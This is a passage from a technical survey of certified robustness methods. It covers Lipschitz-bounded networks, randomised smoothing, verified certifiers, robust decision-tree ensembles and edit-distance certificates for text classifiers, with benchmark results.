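Manifold optimisation changes the training step and keeps the loss and the network the same. An ordinary gradient step would take W off the set of orthogonal matrices, so the optimiser first removes the part of the gradient that points away from the set. It then multiplies W by exp(A), where A is a small matrix with Aᵀ = −A. Since exp(A) is orthogonal, the new W is too.

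### Activations that preserve length

The non-linear steps between layers can also reduce the network's slope. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it sets negative values to 0. For example, it turns the pair (2, −3) into (2, 0), so small changes to the −3 have no effect. Over many layers, this flattens the network just as shrinking matrices do.

MinMax sorts pairs of values instead. It turns (−3, 2) into (2, −3), which preserves the length of the pair and lets a small change to either value pass through in full. GroupSort does the same with larger groups. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Anil and colleagues that GroupSort networks with limited weights can approximate any function of limited slope. The proof covers single-output functions and l-infinity changes, so it doesn't directly apply to a ten-class model's l2 certificates. A later proof shows that ReLU networks can also approximate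 any function of limited slope if each layer adds its result to its input.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses a simpler function, β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the features and leaves the rest unchanged. At β = 0.5 it can express anything MinMax can, if the surrounding layers rotate the features appropriately. Changing β adjusts how non-linear the network is. On CIFAR-10, certified robust accuracy at a radius of 36/255 was 73.2% with β = 0.75 and 72.7% with MinMax.

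### Losses that enlarge the margin

If a network with L = 1 has tiny margins, its certified radii are valid but close to zero. Certifying a radius of ε requires a margin of at least √2 × ε, which is 0.20 for a radius of 36/255 and 1.41 for a radius of 1. The training objective therefore has to push margins past the required size.

One common method subtracts an offset from the correct class's logit during training, so that this logit must exceed the others by more than the offset. If the correct class still has the highest logit after subtracting √2 × ε, the example has a certified radius of at least ε. Dividing the logits by a temperature in the loss controls how strongly training continues to enlarge margins.

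Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an "abstain" class whose logit is the runner-up's logit plus √2 × L × ε. Suppose L = 1 and the top two logits are 1.5 and 1.0. At ε = 36/255, the abstain logit is 1.2, so the top class still has the highest logit and the prediction is certified. At ε = 1, the abstain logit is 2.41 and the model abstains. Training with ordinary cross-entropy on this enlarged set of classes favours predictions that are both correct and certified.

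Later losses are designed to use the limited slope more efficiently. EMMA adapts the offset to whichever class is currently the runner-up. BRONet, a network that builds its orthogonal layers from reflections, uses a logit-annealing loss that puts less weight on examples whose margins are already large enough and more on the others.

More training data also helps. Brau and colleagues report that training on generated images has raised certified robust accuracy by up to 8 points. They also cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%.

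### LipNeXt

Earlier networks of this kind were small by current standards, mostly because keeping the layers orthogonal took so much computation. Hu and colleagues reduced that computation enough to train networks with one and two billion parameters.

LipNeXt uses manifold optimisation, in which each update requires a matrix exponential, exp(A). This is normally slow to compute, but large networks train with small learning rates, so A is small and exp(A) is almost equal to I + A + A²/2. LipNeXt uses this approximation and adds further terms when A is larger, so each update takes at most five extra matrix multiplications. The approximation leaves small errors, so training replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each epoch.

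LipNeXt also avoids convolutions. A filter that blends two neighbouring pixels with weights a and b preserves the length of every image only if a² + b² = 1 and ab = 0, so one weight must be zero and the filter can only move the image by a pixel or flip its sign. Hu and colleagues extend this result to small two-dimensional filters. LipNeXt therefore mixes information between pixels by shifting some features one position up, down, left or right, with ordinary orthogonal matrices before and after. Shifting a quarter of the features worked best, giving 85.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.2% for no shifts and 79.0% for shifting all the features. The design also leaves out attention, whose slope has no upper limit.

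The table shows results on CIFAR-10. AOL is an earlier network with nearly orthogonal layers.

| Model | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large | 136M | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68M | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64M | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256M | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
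| BRONet layers | 68M | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512M | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

When LipNeXt was trained without generated images, enlarging it raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to robust overfitting on a small dataset. Adding generated images largely fixed the problem.

These radii are small. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 36/255 allows a change of 36 grey levels to one colour value, but only about 0.65 grey levels if all 3,072 values change equally. The l-infinity attacks in the previous section could change every value by 8 grey levels, which gives an l2 length of up to 1.74, about 12 times this radius. The certified figures therefore cannot be compared directly with the robust accuracies in that section.

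On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii:

| Model | Parameters | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Clean | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86M | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86M | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

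The gain at a radius of 1 is large, but it is measured against a network about one-fortieth the size. At 36/255, the largest LipNeXt beats BRONet trained with generated images by only half a point in certified accuracy, despite having more than 20 times as many parameters. LipNeXt used no generated images here, so its accuracy might improve with them.

The more important result may be that larger networks keep improving. On 400 ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but extra depth stopped helping at about 64 layers. The one-billion-parameter model also trains quickly for its size, taking 8.9 minutes per epoch on eight H100 processors, while the much smaller BRONet took 10.5.

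### Choosing the limit by calibration

Most of these networks fix L at 1 and control training through the loss. Chiron and colleagues instead treat L as a setting that training can adjust. Scaling a trained network's logits does not change its certified radii, for the same reason that changing the temperature does not. During training, though, L determines how far the loss pushes the boundary from each example. With L = 128, a boundary only 0.05 away still allows a margin of 9, which makes the loss almost zero. With L = 1, the same distance allows a margin of at most 0.07, so the loss strongly favours moving the boundary further away, even if the network then misclassifies some examples close to another class.

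Their method, LiST, looks for the value of L at which the model's confidence matches its accuracy. It keeps 10% of the training images aside. After each epoch, it finds the temperature T that would best calibrate the model on those images and then updates the limit:

new L = L / T.

L falls when the model is over-confident (T above 1) and rises when it is under-confident (T below 1), until it settles with T at about 1. On CIFAR-10, runs that started with L between 0.01 and 10 all ended with L at about 35, within 3% of one another. LiST then fixes L and trains on all the images, including those it had kept aside.

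The table compares CIFAR-10 results for LiST, ordinary training, PGD adversarial training and fixed limits on slope. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. AutoAttack could change each image by up to 0.5 in l2 norm.

| Training | Clean | Calibration error | AutoAttack, 0.5 | Certified, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
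| Ordinary | 93.0% | 4.7% | 0.3% | – |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 87.0% | 7.7% | 61.9% | – |
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 23.0% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 13.5% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 1.6% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 5.5% | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| LiST | 86.6% | 0.8% | 43.3% | 34.5% |
| LiST, offset of 3 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 53.0% | 63.1% |

LiST had the lowest calibration error. Adding an offset to its loss made it more robust but less accurate on clean data, and its calibration error stayed low. But a well-calibrated model is not necessarily the most robust. The network with L = 4 was badly under-confident, yet it had far higher certified accuracy than LiST without an offset.

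Certificates become very conservative at high limits. With L = 128, less than 1% of images had a certificate at 36/255, yet AutoAttack failed on a third of all images at more than three times that distance. Adversarial training had about the same clean accuracy as LiST and was 19 points more accurate under attack, but it provides no certificates.

The table's certified accuracy of 34.5% for LiST is also less certain than it looks. The paper's ablation reports 25.8% for what appears to be the same setup, and that gap is much larger than the standard deviation of 1.8 points across the three runs behind the 34.5%. Clean accuracy was almost identical in both. Certified accuracy at this point seems to be sensitive to small differences in training.

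The calibrated limit also depends on the amount of training data. It fell from about 35 with 50,000 images to 5 with 1,000. Chiron and colleagues prove under mild assumptions that a calibrated limit exists, but they don't prove that there is only one.

### Limits that are sampled or estimated

A limit on L gives a guarantee only if it holds everywhere near the input, and some methods encourage the limit without enforcing it. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) applies one such method to prototype classifiers, networks that store one or more typical examples of each class and assign an input to the class of the nearest one. If the nearest correct prototype is 3 units away and the nearest wrong one is 5 units away, moving the input by less than 1 unit cannot make the wrong one nearer, because each distance changes by no more than the input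 moves.

For images, this comparison works better on embeddings than on pixels, but a certified radius in the embedding space gives a guarantee for the image only if the embedding network has limited slope. Khan and colleagues prove that if the network stretches changes by at most a factor of L, a radius of ε in the embedding space becomes ε/L in the input space. With L = 4, the radius of 1 in the example becomes 0.25.

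To keep the slope below a limit L, training adds Gaussian noise to each image and penalises the network when the embedding moves further than L times the change to the image. L was set at 0.032, and the networks were tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes.

The results were mixed. On MNIST, the prototype classifier with this penalty kept 53% accuracy under PGD changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, while every network trained without the penalty had accuracy close to zero. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 98.1%. On CIFAR-10, the penalty improved accuracy under PGD but lowered clean accuracy from 79.2% to 76.5%. An attack that searches for the smallest successful change found changes of the same average length, 0.194, with or without the penalty. On Imagenette, clean accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.2%. Using prototypes instead of a standard final layer generally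 helped more than the penalty did.

At the end of training, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 exceeded the intended limit. Even a violation rate of zero would have been weak evidence that the limit held, because random noise rarely points in a network's steepest direction. Khan and colleagues accordingly describe their model's robustness as empirical, not certified, and they did not run AutoAttack. They also warn of a mistake in their early tests, in which the attack tried to raise a loss that included the Lipschitz penalty. This weakened the attack and made the model look much more robust than it was.

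An estimate of L can also help detect attacks on an existing classifier. A successful attack of length ε ends within ε of the boundary it crossed, so the margin at the attacked input is at most √2 × L × ε. A detector that refuses every input with a margin no larger than this will catch all such attacks, provided L is a valid limit. For ordinary networks, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) replace L with a local estimate in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. On a CIFAR-10 network, their detectors refused every attack tested, and the proof covered between 62% and 82% of the attacks.

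However, one of the detectors also refused 93.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.5. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2% because it moved the boundaries further from the clean images.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate for any base classifier, however steep. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of the input, runs the base classifier on the result, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier predicts the class that the base classifier returned most often.

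The vote share for class A at an input x is the fraction of a Gaussian cloud centred on x that lies where the base classifier predicts A. A small change in x moves the cloud only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap almost completely. The vote share therefore cannot change abruptly, even if the base classifier's prediction does. A narrow spike near x barely affects the vote share, because the noise almost never lands in it.

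The probability from the one-feature classifier with w = 200 rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over 0.022 units, with a steepest slope of 50. With σ = 0.5, the classifier's vote share rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over 1.28 units, with a steepest slope of about 0.8.

To derive the certified radius, consider the base classifier that would lose votes fastest as x moves in some direction. Sliding the cloud takes weight from the points behind x and gives it to the points ahead. The vote for A therefore falls fastest if A's region consists of the points furthest behind, with a flat boundary across the direction of movement. If that boundary is at distance d, the vote share for A is

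p = Φ(d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives d = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). When x has moved that far, it is on the boundary and the vote is tied. Every other base classifier with the same vote share loses votes at most this fast, so in a two-class problem the prediction cannot change within

certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5, a vote share of 99% gives a radius of 1.16, because Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. A share of 90% gives a radius of 0.64, and a share just above 50% gives a radius close to zero.

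Randomised smoothing also gives a Lipschitz certificate. Brau and colleagues note that Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ whatever the base classifier is. With more than two classes, the certified radius is (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the top two classes. Many implementations assume that all the votes outside the top class go to one rival, which is simpler but can give a much smaller radius. If the top class has 60% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5, and the simpler one gives 0.13.

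### What smoothing costs

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28, compared with a certified radius of 1.16. An ordinary classifier performs badly on these noisy images, so its votes are less consistent and the certified radii shrink. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply when the base classifier has not trained on noisy images. Training on them fixes this but takes longer and can lower accuracy on clean images.

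Another solution is to use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to clean up each noisy copy before it goes to an ordinary classifier. The certificate remains valid because it makes no assumptions about the base classifier, so the denoiser and classifier together can be treated as the base classifier. Hu and colleagues credit diffusion models with further improving the performance of smoothing. The method adds a denoising step for every noisy copy.

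Nobody can compute the vote share exactly for a neural network, so the certificate uses a lower confidence limit from a finite number of votes. At 99.9% confidence, a measured share of 99% over 10,000 votes supports a radius of about 1.1 instead of 1.16. Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.75 after 100 votes, 1.6 after 10,000 and 1.9 after 100,000. Lin and colleagues report that certificates usually use 10,000 to 100,000 votes per input. Hu and colleagues add that needing so many votes has limited most evaluations to 1,000 test images or fewer, and that a small chance of a false certificate always remains.

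Smoothing takes even more computation for segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel of an image. Massena and colleagues cite a smoothing method that took 1,204 seconds per street scene, using 153,600 noisy copies. Their own segmentation networks have a built-in slope limit and produce certificates for 1,024-by-1,024-pixel images in less than 0.1 seconds. They measured these networks as about 600 times faster than smoothing methods with comparable certificates.

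Lin and colleagues try to avoid most of the noisy passes. Their method approximates the network as linear around the input and calculates how noise would spread the logits. It then draws its votes from a simple distribution over class probabilities that matches this spread. They report higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without noise training, nearly ten times less computation, and speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices.

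These certificates are less secure than standard ones. The confidence limit accounts for the random draws from the approximate distribution, but not for the error of the linear approximation. Noise with σ = 0.5 changes a typical pixel value by more than 100 gray levels, and the image encoders that Szymkowiak and colleagues measured stopped behaving linearly within a third of a gray level. Unless something else bounds the approximation error, the vote share could be well below the calculated limit.

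### Certificates that were wrong

A program that applies a correct theorem can still issue false certificates if its code has errors. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three exploitable flaws in the code that Leino and colleagues had published for their abstaining networks.

The most serious flaw was in the calculation of Lipschitz constants for networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network with no special robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer. These changes cancel out, so the network's true slope stayed essentially the same, but the program calculated a far lower one. It reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Among the 10,000 test digits, Tobler and colleagues found 8,682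 that the program had certified but that had adversarial examples within that radius, so true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

The second flaw let the program certify at any radius an input whose logits were all equal, even though such an input lies exactly on a class boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such an input by gradient descent. The third flaw was a rounding error that gave networks with tiny weights a Lipschitz constant of zero.

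A fourth problem, this one in the design, was that the program estimated each layer's norm with the power method, which approaches the true value from below. For a matrix with singular values of 3 and 1, starting halfway between the two singular vectors gives a first estimate of 2.24, when the norm is 3. The certificate divides by this estimate, so stopping there would make the radius 34% too large. Gram iteration, an alternative, approaches the norm from above, so stopping early makes the radius smaller but leaves the certificate valid.

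Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs of what a program does. The certifier uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. It computes the Lipschitz limits once, after training, so certifying each prediction is still fast. The proof covers the certifier for fully connected ReLU networks, but it doesn't cover some rounding issues.

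Rounding is a growing concern because larger networks rely on faster, less precise arithmetic. LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit number format and uses an approximate exponential, so its matrices are not perfectly orthogonal. Brau and colleagues warn that whether LipNeXt's slope limit holds therefore depends on the arithmetic used throughout training, not only in the final certification step.

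## Decision-tree ensembles and text classifiers

A limit on slope is useful only if the response surface is continuous and inputs can change by small amounts. Decision-tree ensembles, which are popular for tables of records such as loan applications, have discontinuous response surfaces. The inputs to text classifiers cannot change by less than a whole character or word.

### A surface made of steps

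A decision tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, and every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same output. Its response surface is therefore a staircase. The slope is zero between thresholds, so a slope penalty has no effect and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. Even an excellent tree has an infinite Lipschitz constant, because the slope at each threshold is infinite. The definition of a spike still applies, because it needs only the probabilities at two nearby inputs.

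Boosting sums the outputs of many trees to get a logit, and fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 1 and the model has five stumps, which are trees with a single split. Each adds 0.9 to the logit when the feature passes its threshold, and the thresholds are 0.500, 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 and 0.504. The logit rises from −2.25 to 2.25, so the probability climbs from 0.10 through 0.21, 0.39, 0.61 and 0.79 to 0.90. No single stump moves the probability by more than 0.22, but a change of 0.005 in the feature can cross all five thresholds and move it by 0.81. If the thresholds were 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the probability would climb gradually, because a change of 0.005 could cross at most one of them.

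Thresholds cluster easily. If the gap between two neighbouring training points separates the classes well, one tree after another can split there.

The steps can also go in opposite directions. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025), Chandra, Gupta and colleagues define a glitch as the output jumping and then jumping back as one feature rises slightly, as when a university rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. They trained a breast cancer detection model with XGBoost, a widely used boosting program. Its predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped sharply and then recovered within a tiny range of one feature, the number of concave points on the cell boundaries. Three oncologists confirmed that this made no medical sense.

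A single jump may be correct, so a reversal is stronger evidence of a fault. On one published model, a verification tool found 258 cases among 2,200 test points where a small change could alter the label. In 35 of them, training points with different labels lay equally close, so the jump had some support in the data. In 137, the nearby training points all had the same label, and the other 86 had too few nearby points to judge. Chandra and colleagues found 34 glitches around the same test points. They suspect that most glitches come from regions with little training data, but have not tested this.

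### What the ordinary settings do

Most tree software has settings that limit overfitting, such as a minimum leaf size, which requires every leaf to contain at least a set number of training examples. A single mislabelled example then can't form its own leaf. This removes the narrowest spikes around wrong labels, but it doesn't keep thresholds away from correctly labelled points. A leaf with 100 examples can still be very narrow where data are dense.

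Shrinkage multiplies each new tree's output by a small factor, such as 0.1. This makes each step smaller, but boosting usually compensates by adding more trees. Fifty stumps that each add 0.09 at the same five thresholds would produce the same spike as in the example.

Bagging, which random forests use, trains each tree on a random resample of the data and averages their predictions. The trees then put their thresholds in slightly different places, which breaks one large step into several smaller ones, but this smoothing is limited. Suppose a single feature separates two classes, and each tree splits halfway between the closest pair of opposite examples in its resample. Each example has about a 63% chance of appearing in a given resample, so about 40% of the trees contain both of the closest examples and choose the same threshold. The other thresholds are spread over only a few gaps between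 neighbouring training points.

A developer who knows that a feature should only raise the output can impose a monotonic constraint. The software then rejects any split that would lower the output as the feature rises, and restricts later splits to preserve this order. A monotone model has no glitches, so a constraint could have prevented the one in the breast-cancer model. But it would allow the spike in the five-stump example, because all five stumps raise the output. A monotonic constraint would also be wrong for a relationship that changes direction, such as accident risk, which falls and then rises with a driver's age.

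### Choosing splits by their worst case

Ordinary tree training scores each possible split by how well it separates the classes, with no regard for how close the examples are to the threshold. Chen, Zhang and colleagues change the score in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019). For each feature and threshold, their method works as follows:

1. Find the training examples within ε of the threshold. An attacker could move any of these to the other side.
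2. Look for the arrangement of these examples that gives the worst score.
3. Give the split that score.
4. Choose the feature and threshold with the best worst-case score.

The second step is the difficult one because 30 movable examples can be arranged in about a billion ways. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues check only four arrangements: leave the examples in place, move them all left, move them all right, or swap the two sides. This is fast but can miss the worst case.

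GROOT, which Vos and Verwer introduced in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), replaces the search with a formula. It scores splits by Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the classes' squared shares. With two classes, the impurity is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mixture. A split's score is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by size. An attacker raises the score by moving samples across the split to make the class mix on the two sides as similar as possible. The score is a concave function of the numbers of samples moved, so GROOT can calculate the worst-case numbers directly and round them.

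Suppose a group contains 50 legitimate and 50 fraudulent payments, and only fraudsters alter their inputs. Split A puts 40 legitimate and 5 fraudulent payments on the left, and 10 legitimate and 45 fraudulent on the right, for an impurity of 0.25. However, 20 of the fraudulent payments on the right are within ε of the threshold. If they all move left, the impurity rises to 0.45 and the split is almost useless. Split B puts 35 legitimate and 15 fraudulent payments on the left, and 15 legitimate and 35 fraudulent on the right. None are near the threshold, so its impurity is 0.42 with or without an attack. Ordinary training would choose A, but GROOT chooses B because it has the lower impurity under attack.

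GROOT also lets developers set the share of attackers they expect to alter their inputs, so they can give up some robustness for accuracy on unaltered data. Vos and Verwer tested single trees with up to four questions per path on 14 tabular datasets, allowing changes of 0.1 in every feature. Robust accuracy averaged 56% for ordinary trees and 77% for GROOT. It rose from 34% to 87% on a spam dataset but did not change on two others.

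In boosted ensembles, the four-case method had mixed effects on clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues used an exact solver to find the smallest change to an input that made each model misclassify it, with features scaled from 0 to 1. On a diabetes dataset, the method raised the average smallest change from 0.047 to 0.114 and clean accuracy from 77.3% to 78.6%. On a dataset of RNA sequences, it raised the average from 0.034 to 0.054, but clean accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%.

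### Provably robust boosting

Robust splits don't guarantee a robust ensemble, because an attacker can combine small effects from many trees. Andriushchenko and Hein address the whole ensemble in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019).

For stumps, the worst case can be calculated exactly, because each stump uses one feature and an l-infinity limit lets an attacker change every feature independently. For each feature, the method checks every step in its stumps' combined output within ε of the input and records the lowest contribution to the correct class. The sum of these minimums is the worst possible score. If it still favours the correct class, no permitted change can alter the prediction. In the five-stump example, an input at 0.506 has a logit of 2.25, but the lowest logit within ε = 0.01 is −2.25, on the other side of the thresholds.

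Trees with several questions mix features, and finding their exact combined worst case is NP-hard. Andriushchenko and Hein find the worst leaf that an attacker could reach in each tree separately, and add up the results. This sum can overstate how far an attacker could lower the ensemble's score. If one tree's output drops by 1 when a feature increases and another's drops by 1 when it decreases, the bound subtracts 2, although no single change can cause both drops. But the bound never understates the possible drop, so it can certify predictions. During training, they choose each new tree to lower the loss calculated from this bound, and prune branches that don't help.

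The table shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy for boosted trees with up to four questions per path. An exact solver calculated the robust figures, so they don't depend on the strength of an attack.

| Dataset and permitted change | Ordinary boosting | Chen and colleagues | Andriushchenko and Hein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 99.3% / 19.0% | 99.3% / 86.9% | 99.3% / 93.4% |
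| Diabetes, 0.05 | 77.3% / 44.8% | 77.9% / 59.7% | 72.7% / 64.3% |
| RNA sequences, 0.025 | 96.6% / 62.4% | 89.8% / 75.8% | 93.1% / 78.7% |

In images of handwritten 2s and 6s, most pixel values are 0 or 1. When a model was trained to tell the two digits apart, ordinary boosting often put thresholds very close to 0 or 1, so a tiny change in a pixel could move its value across a threshold. Robust boosting with ε = 0.3 put almost all the thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7.

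Trees are much less suitable for photographs. On CIFAR-10, the robust ensemble had 41.5% clean accuracy and 25.3% certified robust accuracy at 8/255.

### Newer comparisons on tabular data

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos tested eight methods on six datasets in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025). They tuned every method for both clean and robust accuracy. For each dataset, they chose a permitted change meant to fool an ordinary random forest on about 10% of the inputs it classified correctly. The table gives median clean and robust accuracy for four of the methods. "Robust boosting" is the method of Andriushchenko and Hein.

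| Dataset | Random forest | Gradient boosting | GROOT forest | Robust boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 97% / 86% | 93% / 84% | 97% / 86% | 94% / 83% |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 92% / 83% | 85% / 80% | 94% / 92% | 92% / 90% |
| German credit | 73% / 70% | 69% / 66% | 70% / 69% | 73% / 72% |
| Adult (income) | 85% / 84% | 81% / 81% | 85% / 84% | 85% / 85% |
| Malware | 58% / 41% | 56% / 45% | 59% / 58% | 60% / 60% |
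| Card fraud | 77% / 10% | 76% / 3% | 77% / 76% | 78% / 78% |

Robust training made little difference on wine, credit and income, but a large one on malware and fraud. It barely reduced clean accuracy in any row. The fraud result needs caution, because an attack succeeded on 87% of the forest's correct predictions when it should have succeeded on about 10%.

Gerlach and colleagues also warn that a model can look robust by mostly predicting the larger class. In the German credit data, 70% of borrowers are good risks, so a model that approved everyone would score about 70% on both measures, much like the GROOT forest.

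Bagging alone gave little protection on the hardest datasets. Adding trees to a forest had little effect on the size of the input change needed to fool it, and deeper trees were often easier to fool on the larger datasets. Training a GROOT forest on the fraud data took 2.5 seconds, while robust boosting took 47 minutes.

Neural networks now compete with decision-tree ensembles on tabular data. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares XGBoost with TabPFN, a network pretrained to classify new tables, on 49 datasets. TabPFN scored higher on average on unaltered data (0.854 against 0.828) and stayed ahead under eight kinds of disturbance. These included poisoned training data and added noise features, which aren't small changes to a single input, so the result doesn't show which model has fewer spikes.

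### Distances between texts

Text changes in discrete steps, unlike an image, where a pixel can become 1% brighter. The classifier first divides the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and the smallest change is to replace, insert or delete one token. The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of such changes needed to turn one text into another. Most work on typing errors measures this distance in characters.

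The assumption that small changes preserve the true label is less safe for text than for photographs, because a few edits can change a text's meaning. "The drug is now safe" and "the drug is not safe" differ by one character, and a good classifier should respond very differently to them. Conversely, a paraphrase can be fifty edits away and keep the meaning.

Researchers can also measure distance between the tokens' embeddings. The network's output has an ordinary slope with respect to an embedding, but almost no point in the embedding space corresponds to actual text.

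### Why attention has no slope limit

Most current text classifiers are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different tokens. For each token, attention computes a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. The weights come from a softmax over dot products, so tokens whose vectors align more closely with the current one count for more. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

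An example with three tokens, each a single number, shows why. Their values are 0, s and −s, and the dot product of two tokens is the product of their values. The first token's value is 0, so all its dot products are 0, the weights are equal, and its output is the average, 0. If its value rises slightly, its product with s becomes positive and its product with −s negative, so the weight shifts toward s. The slope of the output at this point is (2s² + 1)/3, which is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. The slope grows with the distance between the other two tokens, and nothing limits that distance.

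This is a problem for certificates, but it doesn't prove that transformers have spikes on real text. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its token vectors have a largest size, and attention has a finite constant over any bounded range. For bounded tokens, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves a limit on the local constant that is proportional to the square root of the text's length. On real text in BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, the constant grew only as the fourth root of the length, so it doubled when the text was 16 times as long. Specially constructed inputs reached the square-root rate, at which the same increase in length would quadruple the constant.

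Kim and colleagues also propose a version of attention that computes the weights from the squared distances between vectors instead of their dot products. Its Lipschitz constant is finite however large the input values are, but the bound on that constant still grows with the length of the text.

### Certificates counted in edits

Checking every possible edit quickly becomes impractical. For the longest texts in one news collection, a single character edit can produce about 86,000 different texts, and two edits can produce billions. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher avoid this search in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) by extending the Lipschitz certificate to character edits.

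Abad Rocamora and colleagues use a classifier that turns each character into a vector, slides filters along the sequence, adds up the results over all positions, and computes a logit for each class. Inserting a character changes the length of the sequence, so ordinary norms can't compare the layers' outputs before and after. The researchers instead measure distance by the smallest total that any alignment of the two sequences can give. Each aligned pair adds the distance between its vectors to the total, and each unmatched vector adds its own magnitude.

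Each layer can multiply this distance by at most a factor calculated from its weights. One edit can change the margin M by at most G, the product of these factors. The certified radius is M/G, rounded down to a whole number of edits. With a margin of 2.3 and G = 1, no two edits can change the prediction. During training, the method divides each layer's output by that layer's factor, which keeps G at or below 1.

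For each dataset, the table gives results for the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. The attack columns show the accuracy left after a search for harmful edits.

| Task | Clean | Attack, 1 edit | Certified, 1 edit | Attack, 2 edits | Certified, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 74.8% | 62.2% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 69.7% | 45.3% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
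| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |
| Fake news | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

Even with this training, two well-chosen character edits made the classifier mislabel more than half of the news articles. The certificates are useful mainly for fake news, where the test covered only 50 articles. Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because a single character matters less in them.

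The limit greatly reduces clean accuracy. On film-review sentences, the same kind of network reached 86% to 89% without the limit and 63% to 67% with it, while always guessing the larger class gives about 56%. Adding a penalty on G to the loss didn't solve this, because a weak penalty left almost nothing certified and a strong one produced a nearly constant classifier.

The method doesn't yet cover transformers. Besides the problem with attention, one changed character can make the tokenizer split a word differently, which changes several embeddings at once.

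Randomised smoothing avoids both problems because it works with any base classifier. *CERT-ED* (2024) makes many copies of a text, deletes tokens from each at random, and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions. A replaced token can affect the vote only through copies that keep it. If each token has a 90% chance of deletion, 73% of the copies contain none of three replaced tokens, so the replacements can change a class's vote share by at most 27 percentage points. But each prediction then uses only about a tenth of the text.

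### Perturbed embeddings and rewording

Adversarial training for text can shift each token's embedding slightly in the direction that most increases the loss. This flattens the surface around the training texts. But if the nearest other token is 1 unit away and the permitted shift is 0.1, the shifted embeddings never match another real text. The flatter region may extend to similar words, but the training objective doesn't require it.

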